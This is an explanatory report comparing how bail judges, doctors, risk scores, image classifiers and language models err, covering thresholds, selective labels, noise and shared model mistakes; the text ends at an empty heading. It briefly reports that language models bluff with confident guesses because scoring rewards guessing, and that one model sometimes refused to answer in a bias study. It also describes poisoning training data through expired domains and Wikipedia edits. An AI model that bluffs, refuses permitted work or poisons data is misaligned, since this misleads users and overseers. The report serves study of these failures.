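# How the Mistakes of Algorithms and Human Decision-Makers Differ, and When Human Overrides Erase the Gains

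## How can the mistakes of people and algorithms be compared?

Courts, hospitals, banks, employers and welfare agencies use algorithms to estimate how likely an event is, such as a defendant missing a court date or a borrower no longer repaying a loan. Some of these algorithms are short checklists with fixed points, and others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from large numbers of past cases. A person usually makes the final decision and can depart from the algorithm's recommendation, which is called an override. Overrides are allowed in the hope that people know things the algorithm does not and will correct it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of American bail judges, raises the concern that discretion also brings back the human biases and mistakes that made the algorithm attractive.

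Which of these happens depends on how the error profiles of the two decision-makers differ. An error profile describes how many mistakes a decision-maker makes, what kind they are, which cases and people they involve, and how confident the decision-maker is when making them.

Much of the research on the kinds of mistakes people and algorithms make concerns bail. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In the places that researchers have studied most closely, the judge may legally consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. This makes bail decisions unusually well suited to comparison with an algorithm's predictions. A judge passing sentence also weighs retribution and deterrence, so a harsh sentence need not reflect a pessimistic prediction, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026)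 note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts.

### Predictions, decisions and thresholds

Even in bail, a prediction is different from the decision based on it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) use the example of an umbrella. Its value depends on whether it rains, so anyone deciding whether to carry one needs a forecast. But two people with the same forecast can reasonably decide differently if one minds getting wet more than the other.

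A risk algorithm forecasts whether a defendant will miss court, usually as a probability, and somebody then has to choose the threshold above which the court detains. Suppose that detaining a defendant who would have come to court does harm *a*, and that releasing one who then misses court does harm *b*. If the probability of missing court is *p*, release has an expected harm of *p* × *b* and detention an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *a*. Detention does less harm only when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). Choosing a threshold of 25% therefore means treating a missed court date as three times as bad as a needless detention, and choosing 15% means treating it as nearly six times as bad. Data cannot settle which view is right, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the threshold as a normative matter.

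The table below compares the decisions of a judge and an algorithm, each working alone, on the same 100 invented defendants, 20 of whom would miss court if released. The algorithm's results are shown at two different thresholds. A "positive" here is a prediction that the defendant will miss court, and it leads to detention. A false positive is a prediction of an outcome that would not occur, here a detained defendant who would have appeared. A false negative is a failure to predict an outcome that does occur, here a released defendant who misses court. The terms come from statistics, where they grew out of the problem of choosing between two hypotheses with limited data (Hardt and Recht, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, 2021).

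| | Judge | Algorithm, detaining above 15% risk | Algorithm, detaining above 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Released | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Correctly detained | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| False positives | 20 | 25 | 17 |
| False negatives | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Correctly released | 60 | 55 | 63 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Share of released defendants who miss court | 14.3% | 8.3% | 10% |
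| False positives in group A / group B | 14 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 8 |

The judge and the algorithm with the 15% threshold are equally accurate, at 70 correct decisions each, but the judge needlessly detains 20 people and releases 10 who miss court, while the algorithm needlessly detains 25 and releases 5 who miss court. Anyone who thinks a needless detention is worse than a missed court date should prefer this judge, and anyone who thinks the opposite should prefer the algorithm. Accuracy can also be high when no risky person is identified: a court that released all 100 defendants would be right 80 times, more often than any column of the table. In a starker case from Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, fewer than 5% of people reoffend, so a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

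The last row divides the defendants into two groups of 50, each containing 10 people who would miss court. Of the 40 people in each group who would have appeared, the judge detains 35% in group A and 15% in group B. A difference between groups in decisions or error rates is called a disparity, and it is what people usually mean when they call a risk score or a judge biased. These invented groups are easy to compare because they have the same underlying risk. When the risks differ, an imperfect predictor generally cannot give both groups the same error rates and also make a "high risk" label equally reliable for both.

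Totals also hide noise, which is unwanted variation in judgments of the same or equivalent cases. A fixed formula always gives the same file the same score, but a judge may decide it differently on different days. Two judges also often disagree, and studies of asylum courts have found extreme differences between judges who receive their cases at random. Because noise makes some decisions more severe and others more lenient, a noisy judge can still have an ordinary average. Confidence is even harder to compare. An algorithm is well calibrated if, among defendants to whom it assigns a 10% risk of missing court, about 10% do miss it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, few studies of risk tools report calibration, and a judge's order to detain contains no probability that anyone could check.

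In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, lay people predicted reoffending by real defendants about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) points out that this left it unclear whether the people and the score were right about the same defendants, which researchers now measure as error consistency. If they were right about different ones, some combination of the two might be more accurate than either alone.

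### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists argued about whether people or formulas predict better long before machine learning. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts weighing information in their heads (clinical prediction) with fixed rules applied to it (statistical prediction). Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well, although many of the formulas were far from the best available. Grove and colleagues (2000) later carried out a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* reports that mechanical (rule-based) prediction was on average 10% more accurate in that meta-analysis, though some studies showed no advantage and in a few people were more accurate.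 The three recidivism studies in the meta-analysis that measured accuracy found people and formulas about equally accurate, so the general result is weak evidence about criminal justice.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) set conditions for a fair comparison. The person and the formula should use the same data, and researchers should test the formula on cases they did not use to build it. Requiring the same data is reasonable if the aim is to find out which combines information better. But it also excludes the main reason for keeping a person in charge, which is that the person may have information the formula lacks.

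Meehl himself gave the classic argument on that side. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he broke his leg this morning. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the formula, so the colleague should disregard its prediction. The colleague has private information, a relevant fact that is available to a human but not to the algorithm. A bail judge may also have private information, since a defendant's file does not record everything that comes out at a hearing.

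The broken-leg argument is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than people tend to claim. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, while a defendant's manner in court is neither easy to verify nor close to decisive. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that experts who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

The invented cases show how this can happen to a judge with some insight. Suppose the judge had seen the algorithm's recommendations at the 25% threshold before deciding, and the two agreed on 18 of their 30 detentions. The judge then released 12 people whom the algorithm would have detained; 7 of them appeared and 5 did not. The judge also detained 12 people whom the algorithm would have released; 2 of them would have missed court and 10 would have appeared. Nine of these 24 overrides were right, and each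 could be cited as an example of the limits of formulas, but together the 24 reduced the number of correct decisions from 76 to 70.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

No real court could draw up that table, because once a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether he or she would have appeared. In the judge's column, the court would see 60 appearances and 10 missed dates among the people released, but it could not tell the 20 needless detentions from the 10 justified ones. Judges therefore regularly learn of their false negatives but almost never of their false positives.

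Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome a model learns from, and here an earlier human decision determines which labels exist. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the same thing happens wherever a decision screens people in or out. A bank, for instance, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

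Selective labels affect how a model learns as well as how researchers evaluate it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes makes estimates for a narrower group than its designers intended. In bail, it estimates how often people miss court *among those whom a judge thought fit to release*. If judges also act on information outside the record, researchers cannot safely fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record. For example, if a judge detains people who say they are leaving the state, the people released with identical records will have a lower risk of missing court.

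Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, measured how much depends on such assumptions. They took 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania courts and trained three types of model to predict missed court dates, each with five different treatments of the defendants whose detention had settled the outcome:

- keep the recorded outcome, as though everyone who came to court from a cell would also have come from home (only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear);
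- assume that every one of these defendants would have failed to appear;
- leave them out;
- leave them out, and give extra weight to the remaining cases that most resemble them;
- fill in each missing outcome from the most similar cases with a known one.

The choice of treatment shifted the models' predictions more than the choice of model did, although the two versions that left these defendants out gave almost the same results. Performance scores were little help in choosing, because all fifteen combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on the cases with known outcomes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The models were weak and had less information than a judge has, and Steging and Zbiegień do not say which treatment is right. A developer has to pick one of the assumptions without being able to check any of them against the data.

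### Strictness and skill

If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%, the stricter judge's released defendants will probably miss court less often, but the stricter judge will probably also detain more people needlessly. Neither fact shows which judge is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe differences in leniency as a preference for one type of error over another, which is different from predicting badly.

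Comparing decision-makers at the same release rate solves this problem. In the table, 14.3% of the people the judge releases miss court, compared with 8.3% of those released by the algorithm with the 15% threshold. Part of that gap arises because the algorithm is stricter, releasing ten fewer people. With a 25% threshold, the algorithm releases 70 people, as the judge does, and 10% of them miss court. The remaining gap, between 14.3% and 10%, is due to the algorithm's greater skill in choosing whom to release.

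Holding the release rate fixed also removes the need to weigh one kind of error against the other. With 30 places in jail and 20 defendants who would miss court, detaining one more risky defendant means releasing one more harmless one, so there is one fewer false negative and one fewer false positive. The algorithm detains 13 of the 20 and the judge detains 10, so the algorithm makes three fewer errors of each kind, and lenient and severe observers can agree that it predicted better. Angelova and colleagues apply the same logic to overrides. If a judge departs from the algorithm only because she wants a different release rate, she will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at her release rate.

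Researchers often compare algorithms without setting a threshold by using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who misses court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who appears. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A systematic review of six American pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. AUC is of little use for evaluating judges, because they make yes-or-no decisions rather than rank defendants.

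Selective labels complicate a comparison at equal release rates with real defendants, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes are unknown. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) avoids much of this problem by relying on courts that assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. As a simplified example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and has the algorithm detain the 20 it rates riskiest. That leaves 70 released defendants on each side. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 missed court, the algorithm chose its additional detentions better than the strict judge did.

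The method fails if a court steers difficult cases to particular judges, and it provides no information about the 10 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate several possibilities for such defendants. If stricter judges only wanted fewer missed court dates, they would jail the next riskiest defendants in the algorithm's ranking. In the data, they instead jailed extra people from all along its range of predicted risk. Private information or noise could produce this pattern, but a preference for severity alone could not.

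### When the record measures the wrong thing

The comparisons so far assume that the recorded outcome is the one that matters, which is doubtful for crime. Studies usually count new arrests or convictions, but many offences never reach the police, and the number that do depends partly on how many officers a district has. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates more, because missed dates depend less on policing.

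The best-known example of a misleading outcome comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial score that American health systems used to select patients for an extra-care programme meant for those with the greatest health needs. The score predicted what each patient would cost, on the theory that sicker people cost more, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score, and fewer of them got into the programme than their health warranted. When the researchers trained a model to predict a measure of health instead of cost, it selected more Black patients.

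An audit that checked the score against spending would have found little wrong with it, but would have misjudged the people who used it. If a doctor overrode the score to enrol a very ill patient with low expected costs, the audit would have counted that as a false positive, even though the programme existed to help such patients.

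## What kinds of mistakes do people and algorithms make?

Comparing a judge and an algorithm at the same release rate shows which of them predicts worse, but not why. Anyone deciding when to allow overrides needs to know both. A break may help a tired judge, but it will not help one who is wrong about what makes defendants risky. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that accuracy scores, and even measures of error consistency, can hide differences in how two decision-makers reach their wrong answers.

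### Judges and noise

In New York City bail cases, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges made their clearest mistakes with the most dangerous defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and police rearrested 62.7%. Leniency cannot explain this, because a lenient judge who could rank defendants correctly would release more of the safer ones instead.

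The researchers then simulated a court that followed the algorithm. If it jailed as many people as the judges did, crime fell by up to 24.7%. If it allowed as much crime as the judges did, it could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. In the paper's New York data, "crime" mainly means missing court, the only risk the state's judges were supposed to consider. Violent crime also fell, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in detention. No judge ever overrides the algorithm in this simulation, and the results depend partly on assumptions about defendants whom the real judges detained.

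Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a simple notation to set out why judges might do so much worse than a formula that has only the file. An algorithm's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded information, such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is private information, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse, and *ε* is noise from cues that carry little or no information, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's own fatigue. Judges can therefore predict worse than the algorithm because they read the file badly (*g* is worse than *f*), or because *ε* reduces their accuracy more than *U* improves it.

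To weigh judges' private information (*U*) against their noise (*ε*), Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from the file alone, what a judge would usually decide, and simulated a court that followed it. The model's predictions include neither the private information nor the noise. If the private information helped judges more than the noise hurt them, the simulated court's decisions should have been worse than the real judges' decisions, but they were better. Judges' responses to what they saw in the courtroom but not in the file therefore made their predictions worse on balance. This is relevant to Angelova and colleagues' finding that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

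The most famous evidence of noise, a study of fatigue in judges, is weaker than its fame suggests. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied parole hearings in Israel and found that the share of favourable rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges' meal break. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in law, still cites the result as an example of irrelevant influences on judges. But in a reply the same year as the study, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of hearings was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who seldom win parole, tended to come last before a break. Some of the decline may therefore reflect which prisoners were being heard, so the size of the effect is not a safe measure of the influence of hunger or tiredness.

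*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Losses in games that had been expected to be close had no effect. The timing of an upset is unrelated to the cases a judge hears, so the longer sentences are a fairly pure example of noise. The extra severity fell mainly on Black defendants, so a random shock to judges' moods produced a racial disparity. Noise and group bias, which are often treated as separate faults, can therefore be linked.

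*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the order of the evidence can also change a verdict, even among professional judges.

### Doctors who test too much and too little

Averaging several people's opinions removes much of the random error, but it helps less when many people misjudge risk in the same way. The best evidence of this comes from *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022), which studied emergency doctors deciding whether to test patients for a heart attack (a new blockage in the arteries of the heart).

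The definitive test is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure and stroke, so doctors should reserve it, and the cheaper stress test that often precedes it, for patients whose risk is high enough. Mullainathan and Obermeyer took 246,265 visits to one large American hospital between 2010 and 2015, trained a model on two-thirds of them to predict what a test would find, and used it on the remaining third to look for patients whom doctors might have misjudged. They then checked the model's predictions against how often the test found something in patients who had been tested, and against what happened afterwards to those who had not.

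The doctors tested some patients too much and others too little. In the paper's 2021 draft, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved, although testing as a whole looked acceptable at $89,714. Many patients with a high predicted risk went untested, and over the next thirty days they had heart attacks and other serious cardiac events at rates high enough that clinical guidelines call for testing. A third of these events were fatal. The draft estimates that testing all of these patients would increase the hospital's number of tests by 61%.

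The usual explanation for wasteful medicine, that hospitals earn money from tests, cannot account for both findings. Suppose a test is worth its cost once a patient's risk of a blockage reaches a certain threshold. A doctor who profits from testing will also test some patients below that threshold. If the doctor estimates risk accurately, too many people get tested, but everyone above the threshold still gets a test. Leaving out patients above it requires some other error, and the obvious candidate is that doctors underestimate the risk of those patients. Like the bail judges, these doctors were ranking people badly.

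A serious objection is that the doctors may have had useful information the model lacked, such as how a patient looked and, often, the trace from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested this on patients whose traces they had. Adding the trace lowered the predicted risk of 97.5% of these patients, and of every one of the highest-risk patients who went untested. So the doctors did have useful private information, and anyone who had trusted the model's raw predictions would have overestimated the doctors' mistakes.

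But the information did not account for all of the missed patients. Many had not even received an ECG, which is cheap, harmless and routine at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. The researchers also compared patients across shifts, because some shifts test more than others and patients do not choose their shift. On average, patients who arrived during high-testing shifts did no better. But among patients with a high predicted risk, those who arrived during high-testing shifts had 41.9% fewer heart attacks and arrhythmias (irregular heartbeats) and 34.7% fewer deaths over the following year. This is the strongest part of the study because it compares similar patients who received different amounts of testing and does not depend on the model's risk estimates being exactly right.

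Doctors seem to make these mistakes because they rely on a few large signs and neglect the many small ones. The statistical model that best predicted whom they would test was much simpler than the one that best predicted what the tests would find. Doctors also gave too much weight to features that stand out, including a patient's demographics, and to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack. Chest pain both stands out and fits the stereotype, and doctors over-tested patients who had it. The paper calls this part of its evidence suggestive, which seems right, since a model of doctors' choices cannot show what they were thinking.

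Group bias can arise in the same way. Age, sex and race are immediately visible, and a person who overestimates how informative they are will misjudge members of a group even without hostility towards it. It also follows that pressure to do less of something can backfire. The hospital's low-testing doctors ordered fewer wasteful tests, but they also tested fewer of the patients who needed testing.

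### How a model mistakes a cat for a dog

A model's mistakes begin with how it learns. During training, an image classifier receives labeled pictures and outputs a probability for each possible label. A procedure then adjusts the model to give the correct label a higher probability next time. The adjustment reduces a penalty, usually −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The procedure contains no definition of a dog, so using any feature of the pictures that goes along with the label "dog" will reduce the penalty.

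Suppose that nine in ten of the dogs in a training set are standing on grass and nine in ten of the cats are indoors. A model could identify the animal nine times out of ten from the background alone, and green texture is easier to extract from an image than the shape of a muzzle. A model that relies on the background is using a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label without being part of the thing the label describes. If the developers test the model on more pictures from the same source, the shortcut still works and the score looks good.

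When someone photographs a cat on a lawn, the model is likely to label it "dog" because of the grass. Its confidence may remain high, because the probabilities of all the labels must add up to 100% and there is usually no label for "unlike anything in training". If grass has always raised the probability of "dog", it does so here too. To give "dog" a low probability, the model would have to have learned that grass is an unreliable sign, and the training set contained few examples that showed this.

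The penalty also ignores how foolish a mistake is. If a model gives a Persian cat a 10% chance of being a Persian, the penalty is −log(0.1), or about 2.3, whether the other 90% went to "Siamese" or to "beagle". *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) identifies this as the core of the problem. Confusing two breeds of cat is an ordinary mistake for a person, but a competent person rarely makes a category error, which puts a case in the wrong kind altogether, such as calling a cat a dog.

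Researchers measured how often ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, confuses cats with dogs. They trained it on 7,393 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, then tested it on 18,500 pictures gathered from the web. The model named the breed correctly 76.9% of the time. Of its 4,280 mistakes, 1,843 (43%) put the animal in the wrong species, a mistake hardly any pet owner would make. The test pictures came from different sources than the training pictures, which probably increased the number of errors, but most systems in use also process data from sources they weren't trained on.

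ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and stronger models learn features that separate kinds of object better, so the number is a poor guide to how often a current system makes category errors. The paper also uses "non-human" too broadly in its medical examples, applying it to any confusion of a malignant skin lesion with a benign one. These errors are dangerous, but a dermatologist would not find them bizarre, and the paper itself notes that people make some of them too.

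A fatal crash in 2018 involved both a typical machine failure and a typical human one. That March, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, and never as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing classifications show that an algorithm that makes a category error is not always steadily confident in it. The, human safety driver was there to take over if the software failed, which required her to watch the road, but she had been looking at her phone.

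In October 2025, a camera system that searches for guns flagged a student's crisp packet as a weapon at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security staff easily caught this category error when they reviewed the footage, and they correctly overrode the system by cancelling the alert. But the principal did not know about the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, and armed police came and handcuffed the student.

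Most risk scores used in courts cannot fail in quite this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that they are mainly older statistical formulas with a few inputs, such as age and previous convictions, so there is no background to mistake for the defendant. They can still be wrong about cases unlike those they were built on. A formula fitted to one county's defendants may be inaccurate for another's, just as Meehl's formula for predicting whether someone would go to the cinema did not account for a broken leg.

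### How a model learns group bias

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list three sources of bias against a group in a model: historical records that reflect earlier discrimination, outcomes measured with error, and too few examples of the group in the data. Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve the problem, because postcode and even age are correlated with race. In American criminal data, Black defendants are younger on average than white defendants, so a score that adds points for youth gives Black defendants more points on average.

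Sometimes leaving out a group characteristic causes the bias. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A formula that ignores sex gives both the same score, and since most of the cases used to build it involve men, it overestimates women's risk of reoffending. A judge who sees that the defendant is a woman could in principle correct for this, but could also apply a stereotype.

People and models can also find different cases hard in face recognition. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates cite research by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues in which human mistakes came mostly from bad lighting and awkward angles, while models were more prone to match photographs of two different people. A police officer who checks a model's match by asking whether the photograph is clear enough would be looking for a cause of human mistakes rather than for the false matches that models are more prone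 to make.

### One mistake in many places

Doctors differ in the mistakes they make, but a model used at many clinics makes the same mistakes at all of them. Suppose 200 clinics each see one patient with an unusual form of a disease. If each clinic has its own doctor, and doctors miss this form one time in five, about 40 patients go undiagnosed, and the profession learns from the other 160 that the form exists. If all the clinics instead use one model that misses this form, all 200 patients go undiagnosed, and a second opinion from another clinic won't help because it comes from the same model. The model may still be more accurate than the doctors overall, because the form is rare.

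The commercial health-care score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined underestimated Black patients' needs in every health system that used it. A biased score affects everyone it is applied to, not just the patients of one prejudiced doctor. But a single correction can remove the error everywhere, which no training course for several thousand doctors could do.

Algorithms from different suppliers may still make similar mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen methods of training an image classifier on pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats, trucks and ships. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 84.5% to 90%, but they tended to make the same mistakes, even when the researchers trained them on labels from different people or built them on different underlying networks. Human labellers' mistakes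 were less alike, and they differed from the classifiers' mistakes. The experiment used small pictures from one standard collection, so it doesn't show how similar the mistakes of different models would be in hospitals or banks.

Language models share even more, since their developers train them on much of the same public text. That also makes deliberate interference possible. At a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges*, one speaker cited work by Google researchers on planting false facts in training data, for example by buying expired web domains for as little as $60 or editing Wikipedia entries in Slovak. While a lying witness misleads one court, a falsehood in widely used training text could turn up in the answers of any model trained on it.

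### Are language-model errors random and free of doubt?

The algorithms discussed so far are classifiers and risk scores, which produce a label or a number. Language models produce text, and Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that their errors are stranger. Human mistakes, they write, cluster at the edge of what a person knows, get worse with fatigue, and usually come with signs of ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will often say so. They write that a language model may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to produce the claim that cabbages eat goats, and the text will sound equally sure either way. If they are right, people's habits for catching each other's mistakes will not work well on these systems.

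Language models' errors seem to be less scattered than has been claimed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, show mathematically why false statements should be concentrated among arbitrary facts that are rare in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has had only its basic training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It is much less likely to get a fact wrong if that fact appears thousands of times. The pattern therefore depends on how often something was written down, which a user may not know.

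Errors also cluster by type of task. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was more than 97% accurate at picking out dates, parties and procedural steps. But all the models did badly at the legal analysis, and the examiners said the work would have been disqualified. A weak human candidate might have made almost the same mistakes, but the models copied out the facts nearly perfectly and wrote professional-looking prose, so a reader who judged the analysis by the quality of the rest would have been misled.

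Schneier and Sanders themselves mention several human-like failings. Small changes in wording alter a model's answers, as they alter answers to opinion polls, and models tend to lose track of material in the middle of long documents. They were also describing the models available in January 2025. Models can still fail at absurdly easy tasks, but "random" is too strong a word for their mistakes.

Their point about confidence is better supported, although it conflates how confident a model's text sounds with the probabilities behind it. The Polish examiners complained about how the text sounded. One remarked that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Courts have had the same problem with lawyers' filings that cite invented cases, because an invented citation has the same form as a real one and gives no hint of doubt.

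A model's underlying probabilities can give more warning of mistakes than its text does. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the image classifiers were much more accurate when their confidence was high, and the human labellers beat them when it was low. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained a second model to spot ResNet-50's mistakes using only its output probabilities. About 23% of ResNet-50's answers on the animal pictures were wrong, compared with 62% of the answers the second model flagged. However, the full correction procedure did little to reduce category errors, removing only 7.7% of the confusions between cats and dogs, or about 140 of the 1,843.

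Those results concern images, and the evidence about language models is less consistent. *Generative Gap Filling* notes that Choi, a legal scholar, measured models' confidence in two ways and got sharply conflicting results. Until researchers settle what each measure means, a statement that a model is "90% confident" in a legal answer should carry little weight.

Kalai and colleagues attribute bluffing by language models to an ordinary cause, the way tests are scored. Most tests of these models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Students marked this way guess, and developers who pursue high scores end up with models that guess too.

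If this is right, different training should produce more visible doubt, as in an example OpenAI published in September 2025. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, while its share of right answers was nearly the same (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). These are a company's figures about its own products, on a test chosen for its difficulty, but they are enough to show that the absence of doubt comes from training and can change from one model to the next. A person supervising a language model should therefore not assume that a confident tone is a sign of accuracy, or that it will never become one.

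### The same case before judges and language models

Legal experiments allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give judges and models the same file. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the file differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

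In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a later experiment in which human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute, a question with a right answer. According to the University of Chicago Law School's report on the lecture, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models, which the report does not name, applied the rules consistently and without mistake.

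Many legal questions have no clear right answer, which makes it harder to say who is mistaken. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) asked laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to decide cases in which a rule conflicted with fairness. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the two, while the models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them only somewhat less rigid.

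Whether this rigidity is an error depends on what one wants from a judge. People who think sympathy has no place in an appeal will see the federal judges' responses as biased and the model's lack of response to sympathy as a strength. Posner disagrees, and asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. He suggests that the models learned the "official story" of law from published opinions, which present decisions as the result of rules and leave out much of what influenced the judge. In the terms used for bail, the label the models learned from would be the judge's stated justification rather than the actual reason for the decision.

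Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This consistency helps if the typical decision is good, but if it is bad, every litigant gets it. Human judges would have disagreed more, so some litigants would have received better decisions, and an appeal court would have had conflicting rulings to resolve.

The models also show human biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, with results from human subjects. The models showed a stronger tendency than people to regard someone as more moral for having been a victim, but were slightly less swayed by prestige. Results varied between models and from one run to the next, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. These findings seem to conflict with the earlier result that a sympathetic defendant did not sway GPT-4o.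 The difference in tasks may explain this, since the war-crimes appeal offered a precedent to follow, while no rule settles a judgment of someone's moral character. A court could not assume that a model that strictly applies the law to one kind of question would be impartial on another.

The table compares the mistakes of people with those of the two kinds of machine.

| | People | Classifiers and risk scores | Language models |
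|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Noise, too simple a picture of risk, too much weight on salient or stereotypical features, group bias | Shortcut features, inputs unlike the training data, biased or badly chosen labels | Facts that are rare in the training text, training that rewards guessing, legal texts that omit judges' real reasons |
| Clustering | Among cases that do not fit the stereotype; to some extent at bad moments | Where a shortcut stops working, or where the data misrepresent a group | Among rare facts and in substantive analysis, with occasional failures on very easy questions |
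| Confidence | Rarely recorded in a form anyone can check | Often a useful guide, but sometimes high for category errors | Fluent wording whether right or wrong; some newer models decline to answer more often |
| Repeatability | Varies between people and occasions, though many people share the same stereotypes | The same input gives the same mistake at every site that uses the model | Less variable than people in legal experiments, but answers can change between runs and with wording |
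| Ease of detection | Hard in a single case; patterns appear in large sets of outcomes | Category errors are obvious to a person who looks; group bias usually takes an audit against the right outcome | Hard for a non-expert; careful expert reading or a check of the sources finds many |

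## Do people and algorithms fail on the same cases?

A judge and an algorithm that are each right about 80% of defendants may be wrong about the same people or about entirely different ones. If they are wrong about the same people, the judge cannot correct any of the algorithm's mistakes, even with the power to override it. If they are wrong about different people, then for each defendant at least one of them is right. Their accuracy scores are the same either way, so researchers have to compare their decisions case by case.

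### Measuring error consistency

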